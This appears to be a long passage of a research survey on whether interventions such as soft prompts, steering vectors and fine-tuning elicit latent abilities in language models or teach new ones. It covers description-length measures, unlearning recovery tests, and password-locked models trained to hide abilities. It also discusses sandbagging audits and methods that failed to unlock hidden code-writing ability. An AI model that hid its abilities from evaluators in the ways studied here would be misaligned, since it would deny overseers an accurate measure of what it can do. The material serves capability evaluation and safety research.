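A course in arithmetic would not fit into 208 bits, which is 26 characters of plain text. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training changed only the style of the model's solutions, for instance by making them longer.

The 15-point gain may exaggerate how much reasoning ability the 13 parameters elicited. Another comparison in the paper, which takes its untrained scores from earlier work, puts the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K. If the test setup explains the 12-point difference between the two untrained scores, much of the gain may have come from adapting to the setup. Harder problems provide better evidence. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the way to the 55.2% reached by full fine-tuning,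 although the untrained and fully fine-tuned scores again come from the earlier work.

The number of parameters needed also depended on the model. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models for the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Success with very few trained parameters can therefore show that an ability was easy to elicit, but not whether the model had learned to reason or had been trained on near-copies of the test problems.

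### What matched budgets can show

A matched parameter budget gives the intervention and its control the same number of adjustable values. Suppose adjusting 13 values brings a trained model to 90% on the security flaw but leaves an untrained copy at chance. The size of the intervention then can't explain the difference. Without this match, a critic could reasonably say that the control failed because its intervention was smaller.

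Models with the same number of trained parameters can receive different amounts of information. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, supervised training and reinforcement learning each adjusted 13 parameters, but supervised training reached 83% and reinforcement learning reached 91%. They attribute the difference to imitation, which they say forces the model to store irrelevant details of the solutions along with the useful ones. With rewards, the only useful signal is whether each attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit per attempt. The model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits, of which the 13 parameters could store 208.

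Matching the number of bits instead of parameters isn't enough either. For the same total size, Morris and colleagues got better results by storing fewer parameters at 32 bits than more parameters at 16. Where the parameters act and how much they are tuned also matter. Trying seven learning rates for the real intervention and one for the control would be unfair even if both had 13 parameters. The control should therefore also match the intervention's data, training steps and tuning effort.

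Even with the same parameter budget, a trained model may learn more than an untrained copy, as BERT's trained layers did with OptiPrompt. Evaluators can learn more from the comparison by varying the budget on both models and recording how many parameters each needs to reach a given score. But if the untrained copy needs a thousand times as many, the trained model could either already have the ability or be easier to teach.

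### Interventions found without answers

In the limiting case, the search uses no task labels at all. *Deep causal transcoding* describes a method that looks for directions with a large, structured effect inside the model, whatever that effect turns out to be. It adds a vector θ at an early layer and measures the change Δ in the activations at a later layer. An earlier version looked for vectors that made this change as large as possible. The newer one fits a small network to the change:

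Δ(Rθ) ≈ Σⱼ αⱼ [exp(vⱼ·θ) − 1] uⱼ

Here R is the size of the push, and αⱼ sets the strength of each term. Each vⱼ is a direction at the early layer that produces a change along uⱼ at the later layer, and it can serve as a steering vector. For a model with 7 billion weights, the method can find 512 of these vectors from a single prompt in about 30 seconds.

The method was tested on a password-locked version of DeepSeek-Math-7B, which had been trained to hide its mathematical ability. The best vector raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 3% to 23%. This was 32% of the performance that the password unlocks.

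No answers went into making the vectors, but someone had to find out which one worked best. Choosing one vector out of 512 supplies at most nine bits of information. That is too little to teach a model competition mathematics, so the gain is very strong evidence of elicitation, and here the researcher also knew that the ability was there. The gain is a much weaker measure of how much ability a model has, because even the best vector recovered only about a third of it.

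A larger intervention can also work without true answers. *Label-free steering* (2026) adds a vector at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B, about 100,000 numbers in all, and trains them by reinforcement learning on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark. The rewards depend on pseudo-labels, which in this kind of training are usually the model's own most frequent answers. Accuracy on the same problems rose to 72.0%, a gain of 20.6 to 29.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval). A comparable set of vectors, trained on 40,000 other problems with correct answers, scored 75.6%, but the two runs also differed in their data and optimiser. In a more closely controlled comparison, training with pseudo-labels gave scores 1.2 to 2.2 points higher than training with true labels.

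The vectors can store about 1.6 million bits, but they were trained without any correct answers from outside the model. An intervention's parameter count therefore reveals little about what it taught. If the rewards came from the model's own most common answers, training probably made the model give in one attempt the answer it already gave most often over many. However, the vectors were trained on the test questions, so the score doesn't show how well they would work on other questions.

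An intervention can teach a model an ability without using labels. *The Master Key Hypothesis* describes its transfer of reasoning directions between models as requiring no training or labelled data, but the ability could still come from the model that supplies the direction. A vector made from activations on a written explanation of the security flaw would also use no labels, but it could contain the explanation. Evaluators need to count every source of information that depends on the task, including those that are harder to count than labels.

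### The shortest program for a task

The amounts of information in a soft prompt, a set of examples and a written instruction are hard to compare directly. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on one scale by treating each as part of a computer program. They wanted to make precise the claim that models learn nearly everything in pretraining and that later training only elicits it.

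In their framework, a task T consists of possible inputs, how often each occurs, possible outputs, and a rule for scoring an output. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Conditional task complexity is the same minimum when the program can also use a model with weights θ without paying for their length:

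C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between them is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

For a dangerous task, a low value of I would mean that releasing the model's weights makes the task little easier. The choice of programming language changes each complexity by at most a constant. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python, treat its software libraries as free, and count the script and any data or weights that it loads. They build short programs in three ways:

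- A prompt program contains a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts them in front of each question.
- A data program contains training examples. It trains the model on them before answering anything.
- An adapter program contains the finished values of a small set of added weights.

The model compresses the text in prompts and training examples, so predictable text takes few bits. In the experiments, prompts mostly gave the best results for the shortest programs, training examples for medium-length ones, and adapters for the longest.

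Some of the programs were very short. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. If this was a prompt program, its script took 3,704 bits and the compressed prompt only 654. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a small image file, reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did not do substantially better. On translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

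Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used the same methods to compare checkpoints of Olmo3-7B with random weights and after pretraining. The table gives the best score at any program length. IFEval tests whether a model follows simple rules such as "use only lowercase".

| Weights of Olmo3-7B | GSM8K (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1 | 26.6 |
| Pretrained | 67.6 | 68.5 |

This is a random-weight control with a range of budgets. The 1.1% means that the adaptation data and the architecture could not by themselves produce the ability to solve math problems, at least with these methods. A control can still score well above zero, as with the 26.6% on IFEval, presumably because even poor text can satisfy an instruction such as avoiding commas.

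Not all of the 67.6% counts as elicited, though. The pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, which is enough to teach it a lot. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, kept improving up to 50 billion bits, about the size of all its weights. After post-training, both models came close to their best scores with around 10,000 bits. But their post-training data included the training material for GSM8K and IFEval, so post-training may have taught them some of what then looks easy to elicit.

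### What program length leaves open

Every program length that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured is an upper bound on the true minimum. No algorithm can compute that minimum for every task, so a shorter program may always exist. They tried to shorten their programs by combining training examples with a few adjustable weights, but this didn't help, and they don't know whether their estimates were already close to the minimum or the idea was a poor one. An evaluator can therefore treat a short program as good evidence that an ability is easy to reach, but can't conclude from a long one that the ability is hard to reach, since there may be a shorter program that nobody has found.

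The unconditional complexity C(T_δ) is an even bigger gap. It is the length of the shortest program that does the task without a pretrained model, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues had no good way to estimate it, so they could not calculate I, the information in the model. This matters because some tasks have very short programs. The modular addition task that Zhong and Andreas gave to random transformers takes nine characters of Python, (a+b)%199, so a 4,000-bit prompt that gets a language model to do it would be no evidence that the model contributed anything. But no known program of a few thousand bits solves 72% of school math problems in ordinary English without a language model, so the 4,358-bit result is convincing even without an estimate of C(T_δ).

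In the security flaw example, a short script that searches for one project's variable names might score 90% without any model. The script's length would be an upper bound on C(T_δ). If the script were shorter than the tuned prompt, the prompt's small size would no longer be evidence of a latent ability. An evaluator can run this check with the same kind of text-only classifier that revealed the patterns in LAMA.

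There is also no principled program length that separates elicitation from teaching. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask whether a 1,000-bit program that reaches 90% should count as superficial, but they decline to set a limit and instead report the whole curve of score against length. The same number of bits can be enough to teach one task but not another, since 654 bits is far too little for school mathematics but ample for a rule about variable names.

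## Can learning curves tell elicitation from teaching?

Besides counting the bits in a finished intervention, an evaluator can track how fast the model improves as it gets more labels. If four labelled snippets raise its accuracy on the security flaw from 50% to 85%, the model could probably already detect the flaw and only needed the labels to identify the task. If the same gain takes 4,000 snippets, the labels probably taught the model to detect the flaw. *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation via fine-tuning* describes an ideal elicitation dataset as one that makes the task clear to a human reader but is far too small to train a model from random weights.

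A learning curve plots performance against the number of training examples. In 2019, Talmor and colleagues used learning curves to investigate whether a language model's performance came from pretraining or from fine-tuning, while Yogatama and colleagues used them to measure how quickly a model learns a new task. A steep curve could mean either that the model already had the ability or that it learns quickly.

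### Turning a curve into bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, summarised a probe's learning curve in a single number, the total bits needed to send the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors for 950,000 words, but only Alice has the part-of-speech tags. She wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% with a code that treats all tags as equally likely. They both train the same probe on those tags, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next 0.1%. The better the probe predicts a tag, the fewer bits Alice needs to send it. They then retrain the probe on all the tags sent so far and repeat the process, roughly doubling the total sent each time, until Bob has all the tags.

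This is called prequential, or online, coding. The total code length is short if the probe becomes accurate, and shorter still if it does so early. Voita and Titov applied this method to ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers, and compared the real tags with Hewitt and Liang's control, which assigns each word a random tag.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags (thousand bits) | Code length, random tags (thousand bits) |
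|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. The probe needed far more data to learn them. Accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

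The method also separated ELMo from a copy with random weights above the embeddings. ELMo's accuracy on part-of-speech tags was only slightly higher (97.8% against 95.7%), but the random copy's code was 53% longer. Pimentel and colleagues had called for a definition of how easily information can be extracted, and code length provides one. Researchers still use it, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

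Code length depends on how many labels there are, however. If the labels are partly unpredictable, each new one adds bits even after the probe has learned all it can. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found that this can reverse a comparison. With 461 labels, ELMo's word embeddings had a shorter code than its first layer, but with 474,838 labels their code was much longer. Whitney and colleagues therefore fix a target loss ε and count only the bits above it:

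SDL = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

Here L(i) is the expected loss on new data after training on i examples, and SDL stands for surplus description length. Another measure is the number of examples needed to reach the target. For recognising handwritten digits, a probe needed 3,395 examples with features from a network trained on photographs and 31,936 with raw pixels. With only 60 examples, neither reached the target, so the result for both was "more than 60". Similarly, an evaluator who runs out of labelled snippets before reaching the target has a lower bound on how many labels the model needs, but no evidence that it lacks the ability.

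### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues apply the same idea to fine-tuning a language model, using the code described earlier, in which Alice sends only the labels and Bob repeats her training on an identical copy of the model. Both train on each label (or batch of labels) before Alice encodes the next, so she always uses the latest predictions. Once Bob has all n labels, they can keep training on them without sending anything more. The total cost of sending the labels is the prequential code length:

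MDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where pᵢ₋₁ is the model's prediction after training on the first i − 1 labels. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts the bits that the final model would need for n new labels:

EDL = MDL − n × L_test

L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. Whatever remains unpredictable after training cancels out, which leaves the information the model absorbed and can reuse. SDL needs a target loss and enough data to reach it, whereas EDL uses the loss the model achieved, so an evaluator can calculate EDL for a dataset of any size.

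Suppose two models each train on ten labels, with all losses in bits:

| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each label in turn | 2.0, 0.4, 0.2, then 0.1 seven times | 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and so on to 1.1 |
| Bits to send all ten labels | 3.3 | 15.5 |
| Final test loss | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| EDL | 3.3 − 1.0 = 2.3 | 15.5 − 10.0 = 5.5 |
| Improvement from the first loss | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| EDL divided by improvement | 1.2 | 5.5 |

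The fast learner improved almost twice as much while absorbing less than half as much information, as one would expect if it already had the ability. EDL has to be compared with the improvement, because it is also zero when a model learns nothing or was already perfect.

The ratio in the last row is the sum, over the ten labels, of the share of the eventual improvement still missing when each label arrived. It would be exactly 1 if a single label were enough. The ratio therefore measures how quickly the model learned, but we can't tell from it alone why learning was quick.

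### What the toy models warn about

Donoway and colleagues work through five simplified cases, each of which affects how an evaluator should interpret EDL.

In the first, the labels are random. With 1,000 random yes-or-no labels, each label takes about one bit to send, and the trained model still needs one bit for each new label. EDL is therefore 1,000 − 1,000 = 0, even if the model memorises all 1,000 labels. A clearly positive EDL is therefore a sign of some regularity in the data. But if training continues for too long, the model may become confident in wrong answers. A final test loss of 1.5 bits per label would make EDL 1,000 − 1,500 = −500. Hewitt and Liang's random tags would not give zero either, because each word keeps its tag and learning the tags helps with new sentences.

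The second case quantifies the earlier point that one example can single out one rule among many. If a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, each giving a different answer to the same question, the label takes 3 bits to encode, but that information helps with every later question. Donoway and colleagues also suggest that a yes-or-no label could pick out one rule among many while adding only one bit to EDL. This doesn't follow from their assumptions. If only one of the eight rules gives "yes", a "yes" label still takes 3 bits to encode, while the much likelier "no" takes about 0.2 bits and leaves seven rules possible. On average, a yes-or-no label can't provide more than one bit.

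Rare cases contribute little to EDL. If the security flaw appears in 2% of snippets and learning to recognise it saves 3 bits each time, the average saving is only 0.06 bits per snippet. An evaluator could easily overlook such a small saving, although an attacker might care only about those 2%. Calculating EDL separately for the flawed snippets would avoid the problem.

The fourth case is a task made up of K separate concepts, which the model meets at random and learns from one example each. If knowing a concept reduces the loss on it by Δ bits, then after n examples

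EDL / n = (KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts, EDL per example is about 0.05Δ after 10 examples, 0.18Δ after 50 and 0.10Δ after 1,000. It peaks at 0.30Δ after 179 examples, before the average of 519 that the model needs to see every concept. At first, each new example teaches the model something that few test questions use. As the model sees more concepts, what it has learned applies to more test questions, but later examples mostly repeat what it already knows.

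Donoway and colleagues treat an early rise like this as the sign of teaching and a steady fall as the sign of elicitation. But a taught ability also produces a falling curve after the peak. An evaluator whose smallest training set had 500 examples would see only the fall and could mistake teaching for elicitation. To find the rise, the evaluator needs to train separately on much smaller sets, because the final test loss depends on the amount of data.

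The last case arises because a model often learns the format of an answer, such as "The answer is X", well before it learns to give the right X. EDL per example can then drop early, which looks like elicitation even if the model must learn the ability from scratch. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer. An evaluator can also teach the format with clear instructions or a few worked examples before measuring.

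### Experiments with known prior knowledge

Donoway and colleagues also summarise experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion weights), Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion) and a model based on TinyStories (1 billion). With more data, EDL per token fell steadily when the models already had the ability, but rose at first when they had to learn it. Randomly permuting the labels brought EDL close to zero, as the first toy model predicts.

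In their most informative experiment, they first taught a model an underlying skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. A task that had previously produced the teaching pattern then produced the elicitation pattern, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* extends the comparison to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following, and reports controlled experiments in which the patterns depended on prior knowledge.

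This is strong evidence that prior knowledge makes learning faster. But an evaluator has to infer prior knowledge from fast learning, and that inference fails if the model can also learn some new abilities quickly.

### New abilities that models learn quickly

Suppose an evaluator invents a rule that a snippet counts as flawed if it has more variables than loops. The model has never seen this rule, but it may already be able to count both and compare the totals, so a few labels could be enough. The labels would only show it how to combine abilities already in its weights. In the toy model with eight rules, the learner's candidates already included the right one. A capable language model may be able to consider a huge number of simple rules, including many that never appeared in its training data. Its learning curve would then be steep for any of them.

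Easy shortcuts also produce steep curves. Whitney and colleagues describe strings of d binary digits whose label depends on whether a hidden subset of the digits has an odd sum. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong, say, 10% of the time, and the other is the string itself. A probe on the noisy copy can reach 90% accuracy almost immediately but never improves, while a probe on the string needs somewhat more than d examples but can then become perfect. In the security flaw example, a rule about one project's variable names could behave like the noisy copy. EDL would not reveal the shortcut if the test snippets came from the same project, because Donoway and colleagues define EDL by how well the model predicts new data from the same source, not by how it makes those predictions.

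An evaluator could check for a fast general learner by measuring how quickly the model learns something it can't already know. They could invent several rules about code, fit the same intervention to each, and compare the learning curves with the one for the security flaw. If the model needs 10 labels for the flaw and 500 for the invented rules, general learning ability is a less likely explanation. The comparison is only fair if the invented rules are about as hard to learn as recognising the flaw, which is difficult to establish. Random tags like those in Voita and Titov's experiment would be a weak comparison because the probe has to learn a separate answer for every word, which makes nearly any task with a general rule look easy.

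### Latent abilities that are slow to appear

A hidden ability can also need many examples to appear, or not appear at all. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), fine-tuning on high-quality demonstrations recovered nearly all of the hidden performance on most tasks, but left a large gap when the model had to criticise code. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that supervised fine-tuning may fall short because it needs more examples than the evaluator has, or because the model does a task better with its own strategy than by imitating people.

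The training signal can matter more than the number of examples. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* compares standard fine-tuning with another training method, ICoT. The model trained with ICoT developed an efficient internal procedure for multiplication, but the model trained with standard fine-tuning never did. An evaluator who tried only standard fine-tuning might wrongly conclude that this kind of model could not learn the task.

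The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can change EDL even if the final model is equally good. Suppose the evaluator retrains the fast learner with much smaller steps. On the first pass, its losses might fall evenly from 2.0 to 1.1, like the slow learner's. Further passes over the same ten labels might then bring its test loss down to 0.1. EDL would be 15.5 − 1.0 = 14.5 bits instead of 2.3, although the starting model, the labels and the final loss are the same. A higher learning rate can also increase EDL if it makes the early predictions worse. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence meaningful, because some procedures extract information more efficiently than others, and they recommend keeping the procedure fixed in any comparison. But one fixed procedure may suit some tasks or models better than others, so evaluators should also check whether their conclusion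 holds at other learning rates.

### Measuring a soft prompt or vector

With a frozen model, Alice and Bob train only the soft prompt or steering vector, and EDL measures how much reusable information that intervention absorbed. The calculation is otherwise the same in principle, but sending one label at a time suits prompt tuning poorly. A single pass over 1,000 labels allows at most 1,000 training steps, whereas Lester and colleagues used 30,000. The prompt might barely change before Alice has sent all the labels, and EDL would then mostly measure slow optimisation.

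Voita and Titov's method of retraining on larger and larger blocks avoids much of this problem. For a soft prompt, it could work as follows:

1. Use the frozen model, with a good written prompt, to encode the first four labels.
2. Tune the soft prompt on those labels until its loss on a separate validation set stops falling, then use it to encode the next four.
3. Return to the same starting prompt, tune it on all eight, and encode the next eight. Keep doubling until the labels run out.
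4. Tune a final prompt on all the labels, measure its loss on new examples, and subtract n times that loss.

Starting from random vectors can disrupt a model that was already doing fairly well. The first labels would then partly be used to repair the damage, and elicitation would appear to need more label information than it does. Starting the soft prompt from the embeddings of the written prompt avoids this, as does starting a steering vector at zero. The validation labels also supply information, so the evaluator should report how many there were. With small datasets, it is best to average over several random orders of the examples. In the ten-label example, the first label accounts for 1.9 of the fast learner's 2.3 bits, so one unusual example at the start could change the result.

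Published thresholds for fine-tuning may not apply to prompts. Donoway and colleagues report that methods that train few parameters begin to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter when they elicit an ability, and at more than 1 bit when they teach one. They do not yet have a theory that explains these values. A five-vector prompt for the largest T5 has 20,480 parameters. If the model starts at chance, 1,000 yes-or-no labels can supply only about 1,000 bits, or 0.05 bits per parameter. This is within the range for elicitation even if the model learned the whole ability from the labels. The evaluator would need more than 20,000 labels to reach 1 bit per parameter.

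The number of parameters is also an unreliable guide to how much an intervention can store. In *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found that LoRA adapters, small sets of trained weights added to a frozen model, stored a couple of bits per trained parameter. That figure depended less on the number of parameters than on other factors. Even an adapter with the capacity to store a dataset may not learn from few examples, as the AI company Thinking Machines notes in *LoRA Without Regret*.

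If the curve flattens early, the model may lack the ability, or the intervention may be unable to express what the task requires. *Look Within or Beyond?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) proves that methods that train few parameters can reach only some of the solutions available to full fine-tuning. The evaluator can test for this limit by repeating the measurement with longer prompts, an adapter and, if possible, full fine-tuning. In *The Elicitation Game*, steering failed to bring out abilities the researchers had deliberately hidden, and for one of their models only fine-tuning recovered a hidden ability to write code. A steering vector could therefore have a completely flat learning curve on a model that has the ability.

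## Does success on held-out tasks show that the ability was already there?

A learning curve shows how many examples an intervention needs, but not what the examples contributed. An evaluator can investigate this by testing the model on material the examples leave out. If vectors tuned on the security flaw also help the model with something the 1,000 labels couldn't have taught it, at least that part of the gain came from the weights. The strength of this evidence depends on what the evaluator holds out.

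### Three kinds of held-out test

| What the evaluator holds out | Example | How teaching could still explain success |
|---|---|---|
| New items from the same task | Other snippets that may contain the same flaw | The labels taught a rule that also covers the new snippets |
| Items whose content nobody could infer from the training items | The birth years of some strangers, after tuning on those of others | The items share hidden clues |
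| Different tasks | Science questions, after tuning on code | Tuning taught a general skill, such as working step by step |

Success on new items from the same task is weak evidence that the ability was already there, since Zhong and Andreas's random transformers also got new sums right once they had learned the rule. Sometimes the new items are also nearly identical to the training items. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on a single transcript of a successful attempt at a task. Most of the models then scored nearly 100% on tic-tac-toe, but their opponent always made the same replies, so a model could succeed in every game by repeating the moves in the transcript.

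Held-out items give much better evidence when nobody could infer them from the training items, but it is hard to be sure that a dataset contains only such items. Many of the facts in LAMA could be guessed from names or common answers, even though the facts looked independent of one another.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The most careful test with independent facts comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove selected knowledge from a trained model. When an unlearned model stops giving the right answers, the knowledge may be gone from its weights or only harder to reach. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed an experiment to distinguish these two cases.

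Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose a model has to unlearn whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The information is gone only if the final weights would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it as follows:

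1. Collect 785 facts, none of which helps anyone guess another.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on 628 of the facts.
4. Test it on the other 157.

Retraining should undo any general tendency to withhold answers of this kind, but it can't supply the 157 test facts. If the model now gets them right, they must have stayed in the weights. Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate:

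recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. One trains the model to make the correct text less likely, one (RMU) disrupts the model's activations on the targeted topic, and one trains it on wrong answers. On facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% for all three, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

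The recovery rate slightly overstates recovery, because guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 60%, for instance, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 52.8%. That is 79% of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge would still have been there.

### Safeguards against leakage

The argument fails if the test facts can be inferred from the retraining facts. Deeb and Roger took a different precaution against this for each of their four datasets.

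| Dataset | Content | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of events in the 20th century | The questions ask for the exact year |
| MMLU | Exam questions | Retraining and test questions come from different groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions related to biological and cyber threats | Filters removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Names and years are random |

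The filtering for WMDP-Deduped left only 785 of 3,260 questions. The original set had two almost identically worded questions about one program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee.

Deeb and Roger could also measure leakage directly on the birthdays dataset. They took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, trained it on the retraining set, and tested it on the rest. Its best accuracy across several learning rates was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. Luck could account for the difference, given that there were only 157 test questions and they picked the best learning rate. They couldn't run this check on the other three datasets, because Llama 3 had learned those facts in pretraining.

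A low recovery rate is weak evidence that facts are gone unless retraining can recover facts that are still there. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the facts had to still be in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. Deeb and Roger warn that retraining might still miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the model.

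The ordinary birthday dataset gave a different result from the others. The model first had to learn the birthdays by fine-tuning, and after two of the three unlearning methods the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would give. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and this was enough to reverse the result, so that retraining did recover the information. Deeb and Roger found the mistake after a reviewer asked about duplicates.

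An evaluator could run the same test with a soft prompt or a steering vector instead of retraining. The test would suit knowledge that comes in separate pieces, such as which program versions contain a known vulnerability, but it suits the security flaw example less well. Deeb and Roger say their method doesn't cover capabilities such as coding, since it is hard to divide a skill into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

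### When the test itself teaches

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found leakage in TOFU, a popular set of questions about invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model that couldn't have known the answers because it was released before TOFU existed. Training on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions significantly improved its accuracy on the others. In a test of an unlearned model, the same improvement would have looked like recovered knowledge. Their version of the set has ten questions about each of 200 authors, so if it was split by question rather than by author, the training questions could give clues about the held-out ones. Implausible wrong options could also help a model guess.

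Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about optimised text prompts. Łucki and colleagues had earlier tuned a 100-token prompt that got an unlearned model to answer nearly 55% of the questions in WMDP's biology section correctly. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to store that many answers. But Łucki and colleagues tuned it on fewer than ten questions, whose labels contain at most 20 bits, so the answers to more than a thousand other questions can't have come from those labels. The search did have another source of information, because it also rewarded activations similar to those of the model before unlearning.

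Feng and colleagues wanted to show that a prompt can inject answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the test questions until it overfitted, then tuned a prompt on that model with seven questions. The same prompt raised the accuracy of the ordinary Llama 3.2 1B from 39.9% to 53.8%. The extra correct answers could have come from the overfitted model. But the ordinary model had not been through unlearning, so the prompt may have elicited knowledge it already contained. Tuning a prompt on the ordinary model with the same seven questions would have helped to separate the two explanations.

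Changing the answer format is another useful held-out test. With one optimised prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took the most probable answer letter as its answer, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. So most of the gain was specific to choosing letters. This doesn't rule out latent knowledge, but the multiple-choice score is a poor measure of how much knowledge the prompt brought out.

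### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Researchers can check how well a test detects latent abilities by running it on models whose abilities they know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* trains models to imitate a strong model's answers when a password is in the prompt and a much weaker model's answers when it isn't. The score with the password shows how much ability there is to elicit.

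Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and competition mathematics. On MMLU, this took a few hundred demonstrations. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk about the work, one of the researchers explains that a worked solution provides far more information than a multiple-choice answer, which provides basically one token.

Unlocking also spread across domains when the researchers fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one domain and tested them on others. In mathematics, demonstrations from one branch or one level of difficulty unlocked the rest completely. Unlocking also spread between mathematics and coding in a model locked on both. On MMLU, the results varied with the subject. Surprisingly, these results largely held even when each domain had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin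 with. The researchers suggest that giving correct answers in general is more salient to the model than giving correct answers in a particular subject such as biology. If so, demonstrations in one domain would switch the model from imitating poor answers to giving its best ones in every domain.

Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, which often made mistakes, ended up more accurate than Llama 7B itself, so they could not have copied the additional correct answers from it. An evaluator can also test natural abilities this way, by comparing the model's new score with the score of whoever wrote the examples. A higher score is weaker evidence that the ability was already there if the examples contain enough correct answers for a model to learn the rule and ignore the mistakes.

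Researchers can also use locked models to compare elicitation methods. *The Elicitation Game* used ordinary password-locked models and a sturdier kind based on circuit breaking, a form of training that reroutes a model's activations on chosen topics. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, prompts that gave worked examples or the start of the answer recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model. Combining such techniques worked better than using one alone, while steering failed on both kinds. For writing code, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models, using either good solutions or examples that train a model not to refuse requests.

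*The Elicitation Game* doesn't establish a fixed ranking of methods, though. Taylor and colleagues built a locked model that resisted prompting on ordinary benchmarks, and training against refusals made their models worse instead of unlocking them.

### A model that never had the ability

Locked models show how often a test detects an ability that is there. To measure false positives, an evaluator also needs to run the intervention on a matched model that never had the ability. An untrained copy is a poor match because it lacks everything else that pretraining provides. The ideal comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the relevant data, but the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls such retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models.

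Smaller models can be trained both with and without text on a given topic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for text related to biological threats, training several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models, which also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the topic. Feng and colleagues describe a model that had been put through unlearning, which lowered its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five samples from outside the unlearned material raised it to 62.4%. The two experiments used different models and methods, but the gap between five samples and 300 million tokens is hard to explain unless the unlearned model had kept most of what it knew.

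Filtered models are imperfect controls. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents, so those models also missed harmless biology that might have helped them learn. Although they lacked the targeted knowledge, they could still use it when a prompt provided it. A soft prompt might provide it too, so the evaluator has to tune one on the filtered model rather than assume that it would fail.

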